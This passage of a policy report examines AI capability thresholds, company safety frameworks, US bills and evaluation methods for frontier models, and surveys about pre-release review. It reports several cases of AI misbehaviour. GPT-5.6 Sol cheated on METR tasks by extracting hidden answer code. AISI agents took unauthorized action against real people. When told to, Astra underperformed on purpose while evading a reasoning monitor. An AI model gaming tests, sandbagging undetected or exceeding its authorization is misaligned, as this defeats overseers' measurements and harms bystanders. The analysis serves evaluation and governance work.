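The threshold for advanced weapons has changed too. In version 2.2, the one METR compared, it concerned substantial help to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The current threshold, CB-2, concerns help that well-funded teams would otherwise have to recruit specialists to get. It's hard to say which is stricter. "Below the threshold" therefore means different things in a 2025 document and a 2026 one, and a reader who compares them could mistake a new definition for a finding about the model.

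Revisions can also make a policy stricter. Google DeepMind's tracked levels bring some risks under assessment earlier, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks in the same update. OpenAI's 2025 revision was less strict on persuasion, which OpenAI said at the time it had moved out of the framework and into its other policies. Companies ought to be able to revise their rules as they learn more about a danger, and a threshold written in 2023 was bound to contain mistakes.

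The company that benefits from a change also approves it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It could finish a model, revise a threshold and release the model on the same day without breaking its policy.

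Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do about a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that the company at first committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a model that meets the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon.

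None of these texts can show whether a company would give up a profitable release. Anthropic plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments about risk were right. A regulator therefore has a good reason to want its own trigger, even if it thinks the company's present threshold is sensible.

### What developers ask the law to say

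*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that states passed modest bills that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills stalled. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with detailed federal proposals, both want federal law to go further than these state laws, but they disagree about what should happen when a model fails a test.

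The Advanced AI Framework, a proposal Anthropic (2026) published in June, would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to hire an independent evaluator and test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic conceded that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capability may then make sense.

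In the same document, Anthropic proposed several ways to stop unsafe models. An agency might bar a developer from releasing further models if the developer had skipped an evaluation or its evaluator had too little time or access. The agency might also act if the developer or evaluator found that a significant catastrophic risk remained despite the safeguards. To limit abuse, Congress could require the agency to go through a court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

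By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a narrower draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, says the bill would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) connects the draft to the size limits in the June framework, so the bill's duties would probably fall on the same large developers.

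An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the June proposals. That is fair regarding court enforcement, which Anthropic had listed as an option. But in June it had also suggested blocking releases over a missing or inadequate evaluation, which is much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe. Before release, nobody outside the company has used the model, so Commerce would have to persuade a judge that both a release and a successful attack were imminent. The reported wording also doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. A 1 percent chance of $50 billion in damage is an expected loss of $500 million, and a judge would have to decide whether that counts as a "risk of more than $1 billion".

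Evaluators registered with Commerce would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that companies could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If companies also choose whom to hire, evaluators still have a reason to please them. Anthropic warned about this "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators at random.

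Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The main difference is that the House bill lets the Commerce Secretary issue a temporary order and then defend it at a hearing, while Anthropic's draft requires the department to convince a judge first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill, according to CNA. The draft would override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had accepted that only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework.

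OpenAI proposes an earlier but less powerful review. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main federal body for frontier safety and build a national law on the existing state ones. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) close reading of the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release as the centerpiece. CAISI couldn't block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by its deadline. Khan also points out that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", the term that determines what developers must evaluate, and that CAISI would develop some of its methods with the companies it tests.

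OpenAI's requests grew over the summer. In August, the company asked California to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. Then, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026). He wants them to apply to the handful of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems, and to exempt startups, small developers and researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier". This exemption works as long as only well-resourced laboratories can build dangerous models.

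Google, Meta and Nvidia have also published safety frameworks, but these are rules for the companies themselves and don't commit them to any particular law. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. That supports having common rules, but an industry standard could provide them as well as a statute could. If Congress adopted Meta's test, a developer could escape review by pointing to an equally dangerous model already on the market. METR found no capability thresholds in three frameworks, including Nvidia's, which instead ties its risk categories to a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy.

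The details of a rule matter even more for developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. These developers can't monitor every user or withdraw the files once people have copied them, so a law that required either would amount to a ban on open release. Lehane doesn't want safety rules to become "open-weights policy by another name", and cites a letter OpenAI signed in support of open models. He says most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, but he expects them to approach today's frontier. If he is right, open models will cross a threshold set at a fixed level of ability, but many will never cross one based on closeness to the best model available.

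### A cheap model that is good at hacking

A hypothetical startup has $40 million in annual revenue and spends $200 million a year on research. It trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold and 3 percent of California's. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into well-defended corporate networks without human help in six attempts out of ten. The model is mediocre at biology and AI research. The table shows what would happen under each company's framework if the startup had adopted it, and what each legislative proposal would require of the startup.

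| Text | Does the model cross the line? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Probably High; Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat | Safeguards before release and protection against theft; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | There is no cyber threshold to cross | Nothing on account of its hacking ability alone |
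| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | Yes, if evaluators place it at the critical cyber level | Safeguards, a safety case and a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Meta's framework, as compared by METR | Only if it uniquely enables one of Meta's scenarios | Safeguards, and a halt to development if they can't reduce a critical risk |
| xAI's framework, as compared by METR | Depends on its score on the chosen benchmarks | The company's own safeguards |
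| Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic) | No, because the developer is too small and uses too little compute | No duties |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as described by Baker Botts | Probably not, if the bill keeps those size limits | No routine duties; a court might suspend the model if the power extends to small developers |
| OpenAI's proposals, as described by Khan and Lehane | Unclear, since the ability is great but the developer is small | If the rules apply, a CAISI evaluation that can't block release |

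Anthropic assesses cyber abilities in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53 and which includes tiers for cyber offense. The startup would not have to write such a framework because the model is below that law's compute threshold.

The Google DeepMind row depends on someone running the cyber tests. The company fully assesses each new frontier model before its first outside release. For non-frontier models, it "may" first check for meaningful new abilities, using features such as size and general benchmark scores. Such a check could miss a small model that has ordinary general scores but is exceptionally good at hacking.

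OpenAI's position is the hardest to apply. A rule based on capability should cover this model, but a rule for a handful of well-resourced laboratories should not. Lehane's exemption is for small developers far from the frontier, and the startup is small but may be at the frontier in cyber. Congress would have to choose, and would face the same choice under Anthropic's framework if it added the capability threshold that Anthropic suggested might be needed.

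Suppose the same model had been built by a company with $20 billion in AI revenue that also trains much larger models. Anthropic's June framework would cover that company, but would require a new system card only if the model was materially more capable than the company's earlier covered models in one of the four areas of danger, or if the company released it with materially weaker safeguards. If the company's flagship model was already better at hacking, the company might release the cheap model without a new system card. The model would pose the same danger to the public whichever company built it, unless the larger company had better safeguards.

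Only two of the American and European rules already in effect would let officials single out the startup's model for its abilities. The NSA director could designate the model under Executive Order 14409, though the startup could decline to take part. The European Commission could designate it if the startup offered it in the EU. Under either rule, an official would first have to learn that a small company had built a model with unusual abilities.

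## Test results that put one model on both sides of a threshold

The startup's model in the last example broke into networks in six out of ten attempts. A regulator would also need to know how long each attempt could run, how well defended the networks were and what the testers counted as breaking in. Evaluators decide these things before they see a score, and two competent teams can decide them differently and reach opposite findings about the same model.

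Evaluators first turn the written threshold into specific tasks, because "help with cyberattacks" is too general to test. They decide how much effort and computing to use for elicitation, whether to remove the model's safeguards, how many attempts to allow and what counts as success, then compare the score with a pass mark. If the threshold concerns marginal risk, they also need a baseline for what people could do without the model. Someone must still judge whether the tasks resemble the real danger closely enough for the score to matter.

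### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

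The range is easier than many real targets. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would trigger an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks. It hadn't tested Mythos on a well-defended network and couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack one. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this uncertainty as a finding that the model "can't reliably" attack hardened networks.

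AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. Under the hypothetical public rule described in an earlier section, review begins when a model completes an intrusion in more than half of its attempts. The older checkpoint would have been below that threshold and the newer one above it, although both were called Claude Mythos Preview.

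Ten attempts are weak evidence for either verdict. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45 percent, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. But AISI would need about 320 runs to estimate a 30 percent success rate to within five percentage points. At its limit of 100 million tokens per run, those runs could use 32 billion tokens for one model on one range.

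### Once or reliably

Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of finishing a range on each independent run. It fails all *n* runs with probability 0.7ⁿ, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.30 for one run, 0.66 for three and 0.97 for ten.

If an evaluator gives the model ten tries and counts a single success as crossing the threshold, the model will almost always cross it, but if the evaluator requires eight successes, it almost never will. The table gives the probability of crossing the threshold under each rule, for this model and for one that succeeds twice as often.

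| Rule | Model that succeeds 30% of the time | Model that succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One run, which must succeed | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| At least one success in 3 runs | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| At least one success in 10 runs | 0.97 | More than 0.99 |
| More than half of 10 runs succeed | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| At least 8 of 10 runs succeed | 0.002 | 0.17 |

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the security company Irregular's tests of an OpenAI model. Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent.

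The right rule depends on the attacker's situation. A criminal who can try again unnoticed needs only one success, so 0.97 is the relevant number. On a defended network, a failed attempt may get the attacker caught. If each failure carries a 50 percent chance of being locked out for good, the model's chance of getting in is 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46, even with unlimited attempts.

The effect of repeated runs also depends on whether their outcomes are independent. A model might succeed every time on 30 percent of networks and fail every time on the rest because they require a technique it doesn't know. Its average success rate would still be 30 percent, but ten runs against one randomly chosen network would be no more likely to produce a success than one run. Evaluators who test a model ten times on the same network can't tell how well the result applies to other networks.

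### How hard to try, and with which safeguards

A test with a small computing budget can miss abilities that a patient attacker would find. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens each on a set of shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare old models with new ones. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

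AISI found no token budget at which models stopped improving on the ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rises log-linearly with compute, so each tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same amount. If so, a threshold is not well defined unless it specifies a budget. A developer who stops at 10 million tokens and a government tester who stops at 100 million could both report honestly and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

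The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The Decoder reported AISI's finding that the length of task models can handle doubles every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens per task, compared with every 67 to 91 days at a lower budget. A regulator and a developer who test the same models at different budgets could therefore have quite different expectations for next year's models.

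Safeguards complicate scoring because a refusal looks like a wrong answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed for biological weapons, with a pass mark of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, which underestimates what the model knows. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent, which is an upper limit. Leaving out the refused questions would give about 86 percent, so the model was probably above the pass mark on this test.

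After this adjustment, Astra passed three of the four tests that OpenAI uses for its High level in biology. OpenAI treated the model as High but called this a precaution. It suspected that two of the four tests had become too easy for models, and it said that laboratory trials might change the conclusion.

Testing without safeguards carries its own risks. AISI's testers give models access to the open internet and disable some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. A tighter setup is safer for bystanders, but testers may miss some of what the model can do.

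### When the model cheats

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of coding task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this from more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way and got three very different results.

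The model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the longest tasks.

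Suppose a law required review for models with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule, which scores cheating as zero, and covered under either alternative. The usual rule is reasonable if legislators meant to catch models that can automate research, because a model that looks up the answer hasn't done the work. But if they were worried about models that break into systems or get around human control, the rule hides the behavior they wanted to know about.

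METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on OpenAI's own results from other benchmarks, which the company had shared. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions in response, but warned the public not to treat its work as formal oversight.

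Cheating isn't peculiar to one model or one tester. In July, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biology raises a different difficulty, because a model can answer questions well without making its user any better at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

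Three of the tasks made up the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI models finished all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect a difference, so the lower rate in the AI group is only weak evidence that the models didn't help. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

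Other results favored the models. Of the people who had them, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with the models also got further through almost every stage of the work. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

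A developer could cite the main result as evidence that its model doesn't provide meaningful help to a novice. A biosecurity official could answer that the pooled estimate of 1.4 is the best single guess, and that even a doubling would be consistent with the data. Both readings are consistent with the trial, but the main result deserves more weight because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance. It is still weak evidence of safety, and it applies only to models from mid-2025. Companies had released newer ones by the time the paper came out, six months after the trial ended.

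By the end of the trial, participants with AI models thought less of them than they had in the second week, while participants without them had become more convinced that the models would have helped.

### Compared with what?

Hong and colleagues compared AI help with the internet, a baseline close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology. A company that counts only what its model adds beyond what rival models offer would need a control group using last year's chatbots, and would probably find a smaller effect.

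Two models with identical scores can fall on different sides of a threshold, depending on the baseline. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, as the first Mythos checkpoint had. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains aren't confined to one family of models. On this evidence, the two models are equally dangerous if a threshold concerns total risk, but if it concerns marginal risk, OpenAI could point out that Mythos had already achieved the same result, an argument Anthropic couldn't make when it released Mythos.

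Open-weight models matter most for this argument, because no company can withdraw them once they are released. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If this pattern holds, a developer whose new model is clearly above a marginal-risk threshold in January could argue by August that it no longer is. But AISI cautioned that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

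Human experts are another possible baseline. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that a skilled person would do the work of AISI's range more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos. That comparison is fair for a company choosing how to test its own security. It is less relevant to crime, because a criminal may not know an expert willing to help, and the price of running a model tends to fall.

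### "Cannot rule out" and "meets"

On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level in cybersecurity. By August 18, it was referring to "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet that level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company believed Astra met it.

Finding that a model "meets" a threshold takes stronger evidence than finding that the developer "cannot rule out" that it does. A developer can't rule it out if the top of the plausible range is above the threshold. To find that the model meets the threshold, the developer needs its best estimate, or even the bottom of the range, to be above it. For example, METR's usual scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval that extends to 40 hours. If the threshold were 24 hours, the estimate would be below it, but the interval would not rule out that the model is above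 it.

If review begins only when a model measures above the threshold, a developer benefits from running few or weak tests. If review begins whenever a developer can't rule the capability out, developers have a reason to test carefully, because they need good evidence to avoid a review. But nobody can ever completely rule out a capability, so a law would have to state how small the remaining chance must be.

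The choice of trigger also affects how much time a review has before release. A review triggered by a "cannot rule out" finding would have started 27 days before OpenAI released Astra on September 3, almost the full 30 days of government access in Executive Order 14409. A "meets" finding would have triggered it two days before the release.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

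OpenAI's experts tested Astra on real software and weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

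Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's browser test wasn't directly comparable because it ran with one of the browser's main protections switched off. Someone who read only Irregular's results might place Astra just below Critical, whereas OpenAI placed it above.

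Both accounts can be accurate, because the testers used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed definition. OpenAI also let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once for many hours. The word "many" in the framework is open to interpretation too. OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system in detail, and judged that these, with its other results, were enough. A skeptic could accept every result and still say that two systems aren't many. OpenAI's finding is easier to accept if one treats tests as a lower bound on ability, as the company does.

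### What better measurement would settle

Better tests would reduce some of these disagreements. AISI is building ranges with active defenders, which would show whether models like Mythos can attack well-protected networks. OpenAI and Irregular could run Astra on the same targets with the same budget. Hong and colleagues' trial would need a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. A trial that size would take time to organize, and companies would probably replace the models before it finished.

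Better tests may not help if a model deliberately does badly on them. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose. OpenAI didn't report that Astra does this without being told to, but concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform undetected.

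People have to decide whether one success in ten is enough, whether to compare a model with the internet of 2021 or with a rival model released last month, and how much doubt should count against a developer, because no measurement can settle these questions. A regulator and a developer could agree on the budget, the number of runs and the baseline before anyone tests the model, when neither knows which choices would favor its side. They would still have to negotiate the pass mark.

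## What surveys and public statements show about beliefs and stakes

The pass mark a regulator or developer wants depends on what they believe about the model and what they stand to lose. These reasons are easy to confuse, because a developer who opposes a review may think its model is harmless or may not want to lose a month of sales. Better tests would address only the objection that the model is harmless.

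### When a review is worth its cost

Game theorists have formal models of such differences, but a simple rule is enough to show how they add up. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes serious harm if nobody reviews it, and let *L* be the size of that harm in money. (In the earlier rule for test scores, *L* was a likelihood ratio. Here it is a loss.) A review removes a share *r* of the risk, so on average it prevents *p* × *r* × *L* of harm. If the review costs *C*, it is worth having when

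*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing by *r* × *L* gives the trigger, the lowest chance of harm at which the review pays for itself:

*p*\* = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a regulator counts the harm to everyone as $100 billion, thinks a review would halve the risk, and estimates that the review would cost $100 million. In billions of dollars, its *p*\* is 0.1 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.2 percent. The developer expects to bear only $5 billion of the harm, thinks a review would cut the risk by a fifth, and estimates the cost at $200 million. Its *p*\* is 0.2 / (0.2 × 5), or 20 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how reasonable parties can reach thresholds that differ by a factor of 100. The harm each side counts contributes a factor of 20, their beliefs about how much a review would reduce the risk contribute 2.5, and their cost estimates contribute 2.

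The regulator and the developer could agree that the chance of harm is 2 percent and still disagree about the review. The regulator would expect the review to prevent $1 billion of harm at a cost of $100 million, while the developer would expect it to save the company $20 million at a cost of $200 million.

If the developer shared the regulator's confidence in reviews, its trigger for a review would fall from a 20 percent chance of harm to 8 percent. Halving its costs instead would lower the trigger to 10 percent, and making the developer bear all $100 billion of the harm would lower it to 1 percent. Only the last change would make the developer want a review of a model with a 2 percent chance of harm.

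### The pace of progress and the chance of harm

Much of the evidence on the official side comes from Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026, for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the federal government, but only 9 percent of that group had served in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The researchers recruited through professional networks and referrals, so people who already worry about AI may be overrepresented.

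The respondents' median best guess was that AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain would arrive in 2032. They split evenly, at 39 percent each, on whether reliable warning signs would come first. Many thought their own colleagues underestimated the pace, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

Many employees of AI laboratories are also uneasy about the pace of development. In July, more than 1,200 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a poll of American adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*,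 2026).

Opinions about harm vary more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most respondents put the chance below 10 percent, but 26 percent put it at 10 percent or higher. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. The survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly presents this median as the share of respondents who expected a loss of control.

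An MIT-led study surveyed 272 experts from industry, academia, government and civil society. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The published summary pools the answers, so it doesn't show whether government experts were more worried than those in industry.

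In the most prominent statements, AI developers express more fear of AI than officials do. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any" (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*).

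These estimates can't be used directly as *p* in the rule, because they concern AI as a whole and *p* concerns one model. If a 25 percent chance of disaster came from 100 major releases, all equally risky and independent, each would carry a risk of about 0.3 percent. That is above the illustrative regulator's trigger and far below the developer's. A chief executive who shared Amodei's estimate could therefore sincerely fear AI and still conclude that reviewing the next model wasn't worth the cost to the company.

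### How much a review would catch

In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 74 percent of respondents rated model testing and evaluation four or five out of five as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, a higher share than for any other measure. But in their written answers, respondents complained that the government can't verify AI systems itself and has to rely on what vendors tell it.

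In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting but thinks CAISI has too little money to do it systematically. He puts its budget at $15 million (the Associated Press gave $10 million earlier in the year) and wants at least $100 million. Under the rule, though, even a weak review can be worthwhile. If a review removed only 5 percent of the risk, the illustrative regulator's trigger would rise from 0.2 to 2 percent, which is still a tenth of the developer's.

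A review also removes risk only if someone acts on the results. OpenAI's proposed federal evaluator could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block or reverse one. Khan treats this difference as central. With the same testers and tests, *r* would be higher under Anthropic's proposal unless developers always fixed what the testers found.

A Semafor columnist was more skeptical of the White House's voluntary framework. The columnist thought it unlikely that anyone would certify a model as safe, and that the real use of early access was to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, for attack as well as defense. If so, a review has a benefit that the rule leaves out, and the developer gets little of it. Officials might want to see a model early even if they expected to find nothing that needed fixing.

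A regulator gains more from catching problems before release if a model is harder to stop afterward, so beliefs about control after release matter too. Of the 42 respondents who answered Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' cybersecurity questions, none was highly confident that people could rein in a cyber AI that had gone beyond its task, and 28 percent were somewhat confident.

### What rivals would do in the meantime

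Trump's stated worry is China. In the September exchange that Sanger and Volz reported, he said that failing to win at AI would leave the country "in a very bad position" and that the United States was ahead "by a pretty good period". If he is right about the lead, a 30-day review would set the country back less than his first remark implies, since a laboratory can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one. The setback would be greater if a review also stopped internal work, or if the lead were only a few weeks.

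The public seems to want both caution and a lead over China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that most wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, but more people wanted to slow AI development than to stop it. In the poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, about 80 percent called keeping AI under human control highly important for the government, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

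A developer also has domestic competitors. Suppose a review would remove half of the risk if everyone waited, but there is a 60 percent chance that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model, unreviewed, before the review ends. The review then protects the public in only 40 percent of cases, and *r* falls from 0.5, the regulator's figure in the worked example, to 0.2, the developer's figure. The developer's low figure could therefore come entirely from a belief about competitors rather than a low opinion of the testers.

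A mandatory rule for every American developer would constrain a company's rivals at home but not those in China. This may be why *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, is addressed to the government and supports an international effort.

### What each side stands to lose

Delay is the most obvious cost of review to a developer. If a company expects a new model to bring in an extra $200 million in its first month, a 30-day review costs it at most that much, and less if customers wait instead of signing up with a competitor. Sexton points out that laboratories release models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. If a developer expects a 30-day review to take 300 days, its cost in the example rises to $2 billion and its trigger to 200 percent, so no risk would be high enough to justify the review. A credible deadline could therefore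 do more than better tests to persuade a developer to accept review.

Officials should also take some account of the harm from delay, because it keeps a useful model from the public. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders fix them, so holding it back for a month leaves some systems exposed.

Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model may expose how it works, what it can do and when it will come out. A developer will worry about leaks to competitors and what the government might do with the model.

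Liability determines how much of the potential harm a developer has a financial reason to prevent. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so one worth $5 billion loses the same amount in a $5 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. The richest developers are worth far more than that, so it matters more to them whether a court would hold them responsible for what a user did. A developer could cite a clean pre-deployment review in its defense, but a victim could cite a warning from the review that the developer ignored.

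Officials are also blamed for a disaster if they had the power to prevent it. An official who clears a model that later helps someone attack a hospital will have to explain the decision to Congress. If an official holds up a harmless model, few people will ever know what they missed. This gives officials a reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires.

Officials can be blamed for slowing an industry. Associated Press reported that Trump considers AI critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market, so an official who answers to him risks his anger by causing delay. But 67 percent of the public disapproves of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a member of Congress in a competitive district may face the opposite pressure. Two regulators can therefore face different risks because different people can fire them.

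### What surveys ask about review

No published survey appears to include the same question for both officials and laboratory staff about which capability should trigger a review. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a questionnaire for AI companies with six questions on external testing before release, but no equivalent for officials. The institute also supported a survey of officials by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which used mostly different questions.

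In *New Survey*, one of the studies closest to this topic, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society about safety practices. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of AI experts on who should set thresholds. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), from the polling company Verasight, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) cover public opinion. The last two rows of the table are both from Verasight's poll.

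| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts | Oversight before AI systems reach advanced cyber abilities | 85 percent in favor |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society | Risk assessment before deployment and third-party audits | Overwhelming support |
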